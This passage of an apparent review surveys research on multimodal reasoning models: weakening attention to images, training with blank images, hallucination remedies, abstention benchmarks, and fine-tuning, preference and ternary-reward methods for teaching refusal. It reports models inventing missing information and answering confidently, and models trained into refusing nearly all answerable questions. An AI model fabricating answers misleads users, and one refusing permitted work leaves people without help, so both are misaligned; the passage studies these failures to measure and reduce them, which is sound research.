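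Jin and colleagues found a similar drift in Kimi-VL, a model from a different developer. They also used GPT-4.1 to label where models rechecked the image or their own logic. Rechecks of the image, such as "let me double-check the image", became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on, while rechecks of the logic were most common in the middle.

Attention is an imperfect measure of whether a model uses a picture. If the first few steps describe the suitcases accurately, the model can count them from its own description without attending to the image again. The lower scores on perception tests are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the attention maps are.

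Shorter reasoning isn't always better either. Liu and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning chains in several ways, including shifting the model's internal activations by a multiple of the average difference between long and short chains. Accuracy usually rose and then fell as the chains grew, and the best length was longer for mathematics than for perception. The models did worse on both when the reasoning section was left empty, so removing the reasoning steps doesn't simply restore the original model's perception.

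They summarise this trade-off in a score called RH-AUC. For each reasoning length, they measure accuracy on reasoning questions, R, and on perception questions, H. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by R, and calculate the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = sum of (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

Suppose R rises from 0 to 0.6 to 1 over three lengths while H falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0. The area is 0.70. If H were 0.3 at the middle length instead, the area would be 0.45, because the model would have lost most of its perception before gaining its full reasoning ability.

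Nine reasoning models had RH-AUC scores between 0.46 and 0.63 on a test with 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions. Ocean-R1, with 7 billion parameters, scored highest and wrote the shortest reasoning chains. But a developer shouldn't choose a model by RH-AUC alone. ThinkLite-VL was more accurate than OpenVLThinker on both perception (63.3% against 59.2%) and reasoning (50.4% against 48.9%), yet it had a lower RH-AUC (0.52 against 0.54).

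The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of reasoning. All the models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, but their developers used different data and training recipes. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their conclusions about training data as observational.

### Training with the picture removed

If the reward checks only the final answer, a model might improve without learning anything about pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training separate models on three damaged versions of the training data. In the first, they replaced every image with a blank one. In the second, they replaced each image with a random one from the dataset. In the third, they kept the images but removed the question and its conditions from the text. They left the correct answers unchanged and tested the trained models on normal questions.

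The table gives average accuracy on the four mathematics benchmarks after training on geometry problems.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Normal images and text | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

With blank images, the smaller model achieved about half its normal improvement and the larger model 86%. With the varied set of 7,000 problems, the shares were 83% for the smaller model and 88% for the larger one.

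This is possible because a model sometimes gets the right answer without the diagram. Before training, the larger model answered 9.7% of the geometry questions correctly with blank images. At that rate, at most about 40% of groups of five replies would contain a right answer to reinforce. Some correct replies are lucky guesses, but others use sound algebra based on the text, and reinforcing those could help with normal problems. Models may also have learned the expected answer format, which doesn't require an image.

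Zhang and colleagues then replaced the images with blank ones during testing. The normally trained larger model's score fell from 53.5% to 30.7%, so it still used the images. But normal training had improved this model by 2.6 points with the real images and by 1.5 points with blank ones, so more than half of the gain was available without the images.

Results from MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks, are consistent with this. Normal training raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.0 points on problems where the text contains most of the information, but by only 0.8 to 1.9 points on the three kinds of problem that depend more on the diagram.

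The gains in visual mathematics thus seem to come largely from better reasoning about text, combined with perception the model already had. They still have value, since a student who improves at algebra will also solve more geometry problems, but a higher score after this training is poor evidence that a model's perception has improved. The experiments cover only one family of models and mostly mathematical tasks. Small differences, such as the 0.7-point advantage of random images over correct ones, may be due to chance.

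The blank-image experiment is more worrying when it comes to refusal. Training on blank images raised the larger model's accuracy on geometry questions with blank images from 9.7% to 14.1%, and Zhang and colleagues found that normal training improved performance on such questions about as much. The best reply to these questions is often that the diagram is missing, but that reply would have earned no credit for correctness in either kind of training. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the models became less likely to give it.

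### Where in the chain the errors begin

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, point out that weak attention to images also causes hallucinations in ordinary multimodal models, so they looked for a cause specific to reasoning. In R1-Onevision, a 7-billion-parameter model, hallucinations in the chain of thought and in the answer rose and fell together, with a correlation above 0.96. While writing its answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image, compared with its own chain of thought.

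They then divided the chains into segments. GPT-5 labelled each segment as normal or "divergent", meaning that the model was relying on associations instead of the picture, and three people checked the labels. Hallucinations were about five times as common in divergent segments as in normal ones. For example, a model might see suitcases beside a clock, infer a railway station, and then mention a train that isn't there.

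Their remedy changes how the model chooses words and needs no retraining. For each candidate word, they estimate how strongly each image patch supports it, and combine these probabilities into a score called visual entropy, E. It is meant to measure how uncertain the model is about the picture. If E for the next word passes a threshold, the method treats the step as divergent and multiplies every candidate's probability by

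exp(−α × E)

with α set to 0.75, so high-entropy words become less likely. The score is not a direct test of whether an object is present. By its formula, a word that gets almost no support from any patch also has an entropy near zero. The case for using it is that divergent segments had higher values in practice.

Ma and colleagues compared this with four existing remedies on three models. The table shows the share of descriptions on Object HalBench that contained a hallucination.

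| Remedy | GRIT (3 billion) | PixelReasoner (7 billion) | R1-Onevision (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| DoLa | 21.6% | 20.6% | 21.4% |
| VCD | 20.4% | 19.8% | 21.0% |
| MemVR | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| FlexAC | 19.2% | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Visual entropy | 16.0% | 15.4% | 15.8% |

Applying the correction throughout PixelReasoner's reasoning chains reduced hallucinations to 16.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, from 62.6% to 61.4%. Correcting only the divergent steps reduced hallucinations slightly more and raised MathVista accuracy to 64.0%. So a model doesn't have to give up reasoning to hallucinate less. However, the method only changes which words the model chooses, and these tests don't show whether the model would decline to answer when the picture contains too little information.

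### What reasoning training does to refusal

The best evidence on this comes from models that read only text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others have false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern things nobody knows. The benchmark also includes mathematics and science questions from which the information before the final question was deleted.

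The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. A reply counts as abstaining if it asks for missing information, such as the dog's weight, or points out a false premise. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Two comparisons match a reasoning model with the model it was built from:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
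|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built from it | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 points, which gives the average drop of 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest. The models often invented the missing information and then used it to solve the problem correctly.

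Scale made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. This suggests that making a model larger does not by itself teach it when to decline.

Whether the reasoning versions are less trustworthy overall depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If we assume the figures in the table are accurate and count every reply to an answerable question as wrong unless it is correct, R1 Distill has a higher trust score than Llama 3.3 as long as fewer than about 23% of the questions are unanswerable. If each error subtracts three points instead of one, that threshold falls to about 17%.

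Not every reasoning model did badly. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, although the two models may differ in much more than reasoning training. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, later improved on its predecessor o3 by abstaining more on AbstentionBench.

### Looking for the same effect with images

Jin and colleagues used mosaics to hide important details in the images of mathematics problems. The reasoning models expressed more doubts about the picture and their logic, but still seldom declined to answer. In one example, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the hidden area, found too little detail and refused to answer. The example doesn't show how often o3 responded this well, and o3 did badly on OpenAI's own missing-image test.

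*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading multimodal models on 2,079 samples, using unanswerable questions made by altering answerable ones. With standard prompts, the models rarely abstained, and simple rules based on confidence did better. The models did abstain when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence. Among systems in which several models work together, those that worked in repeated rounds did no better than those that worked in a single sequence, which suggests that poor calibration is a bigger obstacle than too little reasoning.

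On MoHoBench, the reasoning model QVQ declined to answer only about a third as often as the average model. This fits the pattern in text, but a fair test would compare QVQ with the model it was built from. The mosaic experiment and *Knowing When Not to Answer* also don't compare the same model before and after reasoning training. They show that multimodal reasoning models often fail to abstain, but not that reasoning training caused the failure.

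### Is the reasoning to blame, or the reward?

One possible explanation is that long reasoning makes models less likely to decline to answer. Each step gives the model another chance to fill a gap with an assumption, which it then treats as fact in later steps. If someone asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight, a model might assume the dog weighs 10 kilograms and confidently answer 50 mg.

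Kirichenko and colleagues have some evidence for this. They stopped s1.1's reasoning after different numbers of tokens, from 512 to 4,096. As the model reasoned longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall fell on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and did not improve on another. The model's training was the same throughout, so the extra reasoning caused these changes. But that training may have taught the model to use extra steps to reach an answer. When they varied o1's reasoning effort, the results were mixed.

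The other explanation is that training rewards correct answers and never refusals, so a model may detect that a problem has no answer and still give one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that text-only reasoning models have some internal indication of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it by abstaining. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for multimodal models, between judging a question unanswerable when asked and abstaining without being prompted. Kirichenko and colleagues also found expressions of uncertainty in reasoning chains that ended with a definite answer. Some of these expressions may be habit, though, since s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. Counting them as abstentions also produced more false abstentions on answerable questions.

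The reward explanation is also open to doubt, because reinforcement learning with checkable rewards did little harm to abstention in Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention recall fell only from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The preceding stage, preference optimisation, had raised recall by ten points in both. This was the only case where they could isolate the reward's effect, and a longer period of reinforcement learning might do more harm.

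The two models with the large drops, R1 Distill and s1.1, learned mainly by imitating worked solutions from stronger reasoning models, and their developers didn't directly reward them for correct answers. If those solutions nearly always end in an answer, imitating them could discourage refusal just as rewarding accuracy does. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned on worked solutions before reinforcement learning had the weakest perception, although perception and refusal are different abilities.

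The evidence best fits a broader version of the reward explanation, in which the problem is that neither the examples nor the rewards treat a refusal as a good outcome. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete impossible tasks, and GPT-5 abstained more often than o3 even though both reason at length. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained logic-puzzle models with a penalty for errors, and these models also avoided most of the losses of the model trained without one. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, and the s1.1 result leaves open the possibility that long reasoning chains do some harm themselves.

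A direct test would be to train four versions of one multimodal model on the same mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Two would write short chains of reasoning and two would write long ones, and only one version in each pair would be rewarded for justified refusals. If the rewarded long-chain version still declined fewer unanswerable questions than the rewarded short-chain version, reasoning itself would be part of the problem. If the difference disappeared, the reward would be the more likely cause. Refusals of answerable questions would also need to be counted. Zhang and colleagues already have a suitable set of blank-image questions, and would mainly need to change the reward and record how often each model responds that the diagram is missing.

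## Training a model to refuse

If ordinary training discourages refusals because no example or reward favours them, the obvious remedy is to add examples or rewards that do. *Knowing When Not to Answer* concludes that getting multimodal models to abstain requires this kind of training, rather than better prompts or more models working together. The difficulty is getting a model to decline questions it would get wrong without also declining ones it would get right.

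### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Wang and colleagues call their training framework InBoL, short for Information Boundary-aware Learning. They take questions from VQAv2 (everyday photographs), Oven (pictures of things that have Wikipedia entries) and ScienceQA (science questions), and estimate the model's confidence on each one by repeated sampling. They add unanswerable questions, which get a confidence of 0, and leave out any that the model already declines. The confidence then determines the reply that the model learns to give:

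- If it is above 0.8, the question counts as known and the target is the correct answer.
- If it is below 0.2, the question counts as unknown and the target is a refusal from the list of stock sentences.
- If it lies in between, the question counts as mixed and they drop it.

This produces about 11,000 examples, about a quarter of them with refusals. Wang and colleagues then fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 on them for one pass using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For example, the model would learn to say "four" if it had counted four tagged suitcases in nine replies out of ten, but "Sorry, I don't know the answer to that" if it had done so only once.

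Even when a developer has the correct answer to a question, it may be better to train the model to refuse, because training a model on answers it doesn't know can backfire. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on the correct answers to factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. On the benchmark's test questions, its wrong answers rose from 48.1% to 75.7% and its correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.3%. The model had declined about a fifth of the questions before fine-tuning and declined none afterwards. The researchers suggest that learning to state facts it didn't know encouraged the model to make things up.

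Fine-tuning on refusals has the opposite weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can make their models overly cautious. The correct answers in the training set differ from question to question, while the refusals come from about two dozen similar sentences, so the model can lower its loss quickly by making those sentences more likely for every question. The loss does not directly penalise refusing a question the model can answer. Such a refusal becomes less likely only because the correct answer becomes more likely.

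The effect can be extreme on unfamiliar questions. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an earlier text-only method. They changed the training answer to "I don't know" only if the model got the question wrong in all 256 attempts, a far stricter test of ignorance than InBoL's. Yet on GSM8K, a set of maths problems unlike the training questions, the trained model refused 91.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 2.4%, compared with 83.0% for the original model.

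### Preference pairs weighted by confidence

Preference pairs let a developer show the model which refusals to avoid. Wang and colleagues use about 24,000 pairs, which rank the correct answer above a refusal for known questions and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. They also bring back mixed questions at this stage, with two pairs each, one ranking the correct answer above a wrong answer and the other ranking a refusal above a wrong answer.

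Their loss, confidence-aware DPO (CA-DPO), uses the model's confidence c to divide the weight between the two pairs. Write ℓ(y⁺, y⁻) for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻. For a mixed question, the new loss is

L = c × ℓ(correct, wrong) + (1 − c) × ℓ(refusal, wrong)

For known and unknown questions there is only one pair, so the weights add up to one and the formula becomes ordinary DPO.

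Suppose the model counts the tagged suitcases correctly in six replies out of ten and otherwise says "three". Its confidence is 0.6, so

L = 0.6 × ℓ("four", "three") + 0.4 × ℓ(refusal, "three")

Before training, each ℓ is 0.69, and so is their weighted average. The first update raises the log-probability of "four" one and a half times as strongly as that of the refusal, and lowers that of "three" with the combined force of both. Suppose the log-probabilities eventually change by +3 for "four", +2 for the refusal and −5 for "three". With β at 0.1,

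L = −0.6 × log σ(0.8) − 0.4 × log σ(0.7) ≈ 0.38

"Four" is now about 20 times as likely as before, the refusal about seven times as likely, and "three" about 1/150 as likely. If the confidence had been 0.3, training would have pushed the model more strongly toward the refusal than toward "four".

Neither pair compares "four" with the refusal, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to prefer one over the other. The weights affect only how strongly training favours each of them over the wrong answer. The weights are equal at a confidence of 0.5, which is also the break-even point for answering under the trust score. With an error penalty of 3, a model should refuse a question it has only a 60% chance of getting right, but CA-DPO would still favour the answer. A developer using that penalty would probably need different weights.

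Wang and colleagues compared their confidence-weighted loss with plain DPO, which weights all pairs equally. On four benchmarks that they didn't use for training, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 had an average trust score of 31.7 with their loss and 26.1 with plain DPO on the same pairs. With plain DPO, the score rose to 30.1 when mixed questions had only the pair that prefers a refusal. On questions from the same sources as the training data, the model scored 28.5 with their loss and 28.3 with plain DPO when mixed questions had only the pair that prefers the correct answer. Weighting by confidence seems to help, but much of the benefit comes from choosing the right pairs for mixed questions.

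### Fine-tuning and preference training on the same questions

Song and colleagues compared several methods on their filtered InfoSeek questions, a dataset they call Visual-Idk. About 60% of the training questions are known and 40% unknown. Their single threshold is 0.7, so they would train the model to refuse the suitcase question at a confidence of 0.6. They rank the correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above the model's most confident wrong answer for unknown ones.

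One of their methods, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), adds a preference term to the fine-tuning loss:

L = −log π(y⁺) − w × log σ( log( odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ) ), where odds(y) = π(y) / (1 − π(y))

The weight w determines how much the preference matters. Suppose that, for a question it knows, a model gives the correct answer and a refusal a probability of 0.3 each. The odds are equal, so the preference term (before weighting) is 0.69. If training raises the correct answer to 0.5 and lowers the refusal to 0.1, the odds become 1 and 0.11, and the term falls to 0.11. Unlike DPO, this method needs no reference model, and neither does CPO, which was also tested.

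The table gives their results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 without examples in the prompt. All figures are shares of the whole test set, in which 40% of the questions are unknown.

| Training | Correct answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Truthful Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 58.3% |
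| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse about 82% of the unknown questions, but the model lost a quarter of its correct answers. With ORPO, it kept its correct answers but refused only about 35% of the unknown questions. The likely reason is that ORPO also trains the model against refusing. In fine-tuning, a refusal is the target for 40% of the questions and never a reply to avoid. In ORPO's preference pairs, it is the preferred reply for 40% of the questions and the rejected reply for the other 60%, so training discourages refusing more often than it encourages it.

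Song and colleagues describe preference training as starting from the fine-tuned model. If so, ORPO restored the lost correct answers but removed more than half of the justified refusals. DPO removed most of the justified refusals, and the model then answered more questions correctly than it had at the start.

Fine-tuning has the highest Truthful Rate in this setting, although Song and colleagues describe ORPO's 60.0% as the leading score. The two might rank differently on the trust score, but the published figures don't separate errors from needless refusals. Depending on how many of the remaining replies were wrong, the trust score could be anywhere from 1.5 to 34.4 points out of 100 for the fine-tuned model and from 5.9 to 45.9 for ORPO. Publishing the total number of refusals would show which model scores higher.

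The abstract reports a rise in the Truthful Rate from 57.9% to 67.3%. These are the results for the untrained model and for CPO in a different setting, where the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know, one example of an answer and one of a refusal. The fine-tuned model became even more cautious with this prompt, and its correct answers fell to 27.6%. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning scored slightly lower than no training (67.3% against 69.4%), while ORPO reached 76.6%. A model already fine-tuned to refuse may therefore respond badly to a further instruction to do so.

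The training partly carried over to ScienceQA, which Song and colleagues did not train on. With examples in the prompt, ORPO raised the Truthful Rate there from 56.1% to 63.8%, while correct answers fell from 30.3% to 28.1%. They also report refusal rates of up to 95.6% on unanswerable VizWiz questions and 93.9% on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. But the PMC-VQA questions do have answers, and every refusal counts as a success in this test, so a model that refused everything would get 100%.

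To find out whether ORPO had taught the model to recognise its limits, the researchers measured how likely it was to write "I don't know." The average log-probability per token rose from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions, but also from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. They regard the gap between the two as proof that the model has learned its limits, but the gap was already 0.08 before training and grew only to 0.13. Training mostly made the model more likely to refuse any question, whether or not it knew the answer.

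### Giving refusals their own reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a correct answer with +1, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −λ. This scoring rule matches the trust score when λ is 1. Researchers call it a ternary reward, because it has three values, and compare it with a binary reward that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else.

Suppose a model uses GRPO and produces four replies to a question, one refusal and three wrong answers. The binary reward gives all four −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With the ternary reward and λ at 1, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.75 and their standard deviation about 0.43, so the refusal has an advantage of

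(0 − (−0.75)) / 0.43 ≈ +1.7

and each wrong answer has about −0.6. Training therefore makes the refusal more likely.

Now suppose one of the wrong answers had been correct. The correct reply would have an advantage of about +1.5 and the refusal +0.3, so training would still encourage the model to refuse, though less strongly. If two replies were correct and one wrong, the refusal's advantage would be −0.3. In general, a refusal gains whenever the group's average reward is below zero. Let p̂ be the share of correct replies among those that attempt an answer. The average is below zero when

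p̂ < λ / (1 + λ)

This is the earlier break-even rule for answering. The group of replies therefore does the work of a confidence estimate, and the developer doesn't have to sort questions into known and unknown in advance. (Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as one that penalises refusal, but by this calculation it does so only if the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones.)

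The size of the penalty λ doesn't affect the advantages in groups that contain only refusals and wrong answers, because a larger penalty increases both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation of the rewards by the same factor. The size matters when the model sometimes gets the question right, because it determines how often the model must be right for answering to earn more reward on average than refusing.

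### What ternary rewards have achieved in text

Most published numbers come from text-only models. Wei and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on CRAG questions. In the setting below, the model received search results with each question.

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
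| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and roughly halved the errors. Without search results, the loss of accuracy was larger. The smaller Qwen model answered 35.3% of questions correctly and 64.5% wrongly after training with the binary reward, and 24.9% correctly and 8.7% wrongly with the ternary one. The ternary reward did not cause the collapse on mathematical problems that R-Tuning did. On GSM8K, the model refused only 2.7% of the questions and got 84.6% right.

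Wei and colleagues tried adding a fixed record of what the model knew, and used it to reward refusals on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the trust score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspect that the record became outdated as the model learned.

They also tried different rewards for refusing. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so only the relative distances between the three rewards matter. If a correct answer earns 1, a refusal r and a wrong answer −1, the equivalent error penalty is

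λ = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

A refusal reward of −0.5 is therefore equivalent to an error penalty of 1/3, and a reward of +0.5 to a penalty of 3. Raising the reward from −0.5 to +0.5 increased refusals from 15.4% to 33.7% and reduced wrong answers from 26.9% to 15.8%. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the highest score, but that score uses an error penalty of 1. By their figures, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0 if the error penalty were above about 1.7.

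Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. During training on logic puzzles, a model without an error penalty gave wrong answers about 15% of the time, while penalties of 1, 2 and 5 reduced this to below 2%. The penalized models refused about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

They also trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on the harder problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by only about one percentage point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model refused about a third of the problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 loses about seven correct answers for each error it avoids, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

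Mohamadi and colleagues found it more reliable to train a separate model for each penalty than to train one model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, though a single model would be more convenient. The single model, trained with penalties from 0 to 10, refused more often when the stated penalty was higher, but its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

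A system can also pass a question that one model refuses to a less cautious model. On MATH, asking the models trained with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 in turn, and stopping at the first answer, gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong. Using only the model trained with a penalty of 1 gave similar results.

### Adjusting refusals to the difficulty of the question

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, argue that a refusal should earn more on a hard question than on an easy one. They first tried to make the refusal's reward 1 − 2p̂. On a hard question, this raised the group's average and so reduced the advantage of any correct answer, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points compared with the ordinary ternary reward. Their final method calculates the ordinary advantages first and then changes only those of refusals:

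new advantage of a refusal = old advantage + (1 − 2p̂)

If eight replies include one correct answer, one refusal and six wrong answers, p̂ is 1/7, so the refusal's advantage rises from about 0.9 to 1.6. The correct answer's advantage stays at about 2.3.

Pan and colleagues are not quite right that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult, because the group's average already reflects how often the model succeeds. Both methods begin to favour refusing when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so the adjustment strengthens the push towards answering or refusing but never reverses it.

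This may explain why the improvement is small. On AbstentionBench, Pan and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. Their method beat the ordinary ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, theirs would still win on at least 17 about a third of the time, and they compared only one training run of each. They also claim in the abstract to have the best F1 in five of six categories. But in the main results, which show one dataset per category, their method comes first outright in only one category with Llama 3.1 and two with Qwen3.

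### Models that never refuse and models that always do

Two models can respond very differently to the same rewards. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small text-only models, Granite 3.3 and Qwen3, on multiple-choice medical questions. When the reward for refusing was 0, Granite refused 78% of the questions and Qwen3 refused 16%. When it was 0.3, Granite refused all of them and Qwen3 refused 41%.

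Granite's behaviour is more rational than it looks. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model gains from answering only if it has a better than 50% chance of being right, so if Granite can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can do is refuse everything. Qwen3 got 67.5% right and would gain from answering even if it couldn't tell them apart either. Rewarding refusals can teach a model to refuse selectively only if it can tell to some extent when it is likely to be wrong.

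In other cases, refusing everything is a failure of training. Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 refused every puzzle, although the model trained with a penalty of 10 answered some and earned a positive score even when the penalty was 20. Once every reply in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are 0 and the model gets no signal to try answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of such collapses and notes that other researchers have reported an "abstention trap". Its proposed fix resembles a method in which the model reports its confidence and is rewarded for both correct answers and accurate confidence.

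A model that starts refusing too often during training can recover. Partway through training, the puzzle model with a penalty of 10 refused 97% of the easy puzzles, but it later returned to refusing about 10% of them. A developer who stopped the run then would have concluded that the penalty was far too high.

The opposite problem arises when a model almost never refuses before reinforcement learning. Granite refused only 0.03% of the problems in MATH, even when the prompt allowed it to. With eight replies per question, about one group in 400 would contain a refusal, so the reward had almost no refusals to reinforce. After reinforcement learning alone, the model refused none of the problems.

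Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on refusals first. They tried two sets of examples, one with refusals on a random 30% of the questions and one with refusals on the questions the model had got wrong. The second set left the model refusing about 60% of the time after fine-tuning, even though it sounds more sensible, and reinforcement learning did not fix this.

| Training on MATH | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
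|---|---|---|---|
| None, with refusal allowed | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random refusals first | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Refusals on wrong answers first | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The model that never refused has the highest trust score, 32 points. The one trained on random refusals has 9, and it would score higher only if an error counted at least about four times as much as a correct answer. These numbers are rough because the test set had around 100 questions and the refusal rewards differed. But in this case, better reasoning did more for the trust score than refusals did.

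### Using these rewards with images

The ternary reward doesn't depend on the type of input, so it could also be used to train visual models, with existing visual datasets and InBoL's unanswerable questions as training data. Work on this has begun, including a conference paper by Jian and colleagues on reliability-oriented reinforcement learning for visual language models, cited in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

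When a question comes with an image, a model may get several replies in a group right by guessing from the wording alone, and the reward would then discourage it from refusing. Adding copies of the questions with blank or mismatched images would help correct this. If the developer penalized every answer to a copy as an error, even one that matched the original answer, the model could avoid the penalty only by refusing.

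Models that create images also need to learn to refuse. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) finds that neither editing ability nor prompting makes image-editing models reliably refuse impossible requests. Its training method, VisTA, pairs each feasible request with a closely related infeasible one. The model first writes out its reasoning, then either produces the image or declines and explains which requirement it can't meet. All the examples train the reasoning, but only the feasible ones train image generation.

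Close pairs like these make it harder for the model to rely on superficial cues. *From Knowing to Abstaining* describes a benchmark that makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier given only the image could identify the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy. A model trained on such data might learn to refuse whenever a table has a blank cell, even when the question is about a different part of the table.

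VisTA's written reasoning also gives the model more to learn from than a stock apology does. However, a model can be right to refuse and still give a faulty reason, a problem that *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines.

### Thresholds, the share of refusals and the order of stages

A developer who uses fine-tuning or preference pairs has to choose which questions to label as unknown. Wang and colleagues tried pairs of thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 for fine-tuning, and the widest gap, which excludes the most questions with mixed results, gave the best trust scores. They did not test wider gaps, such as 0.1 to 0.9, which might work even better. A wide gap avoids training the model to refuse questions it often gets right, but gives the model no examples of close decisions.

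The right thresholds also depend on the error penalty. Someone who penalizes errors heavily would want the model to refuse questions that it answers correctly 70% or 80% of the time, but InBoL's fine-tuning data contain no such refusals. CA-DPO includes these questions among its mixed pairs but gives most of the weight to answering them.

The evidence favours making refusals a minority of the training examples. Wang and colleagues varied the share of refusals in a fixed total of 11,000 fine-tuning examples, and the trust score was highest at 25%. For CA-DPO, the best ratio of unknown to mixed to known questions was 1:1:2. They made these comparisons on the same groups of test sets as their main results, so the chosen settings may look slightly better than they are. Based on their results at 60%, Jha and colleagues suggest keeping refusals to around 20–30% when the refusal examples come from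 the model's own errors. A model that gets most of the available questions wrong will need extra known questions to bring refusals down to that share.

If a model rarely refuses, it makes sense to start with fine-tuning, because neither preference training nor reinforcement learning works well on replies the model would almost never write. Either method can then reduce the over-refusal. But Song and colleagues' results suggest that this second stage can also remove most of the justified refusals, so a developer should measure those again at the end.

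Training to improve perception or reasoning should come before refusal training, because it changes which questions the model can answer and so makes earlier labels outdated.

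## What instructions, thresholds and checkers achieve without retraining

The choice between better perception and refusal training omits a third option, which is to get a model to decline without changing its parameters. A developer can tell the model that it may decline, state the penalty for an error, discard answers that have low confidence or vary between attempts, or have a second model check the first. These methods don't rely on training labels that go out of date, and most of them work with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

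### A benchmark made from damaged questions

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (April 2026) introduces MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 samples, and uses it to compare all of these methods. About 45% of the samples are unanswerable. 553 samples come from ten science, medical and engineering subjects in MMMU, and 1,526 come from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents.

The researchers had 22 ways to make an answerable question unanswerable, and chose one based on where the answer was. If an MMMU question depended on its picture, they covered the picture with black rectangles, cropped out half of it, blurred it, or darkened it. They also rewrote questions to ask about something absent or to allow several answers. For documents, they hid pages, changed numbers, added a note that contradicted the text, or asked about a year the document didn't cover.

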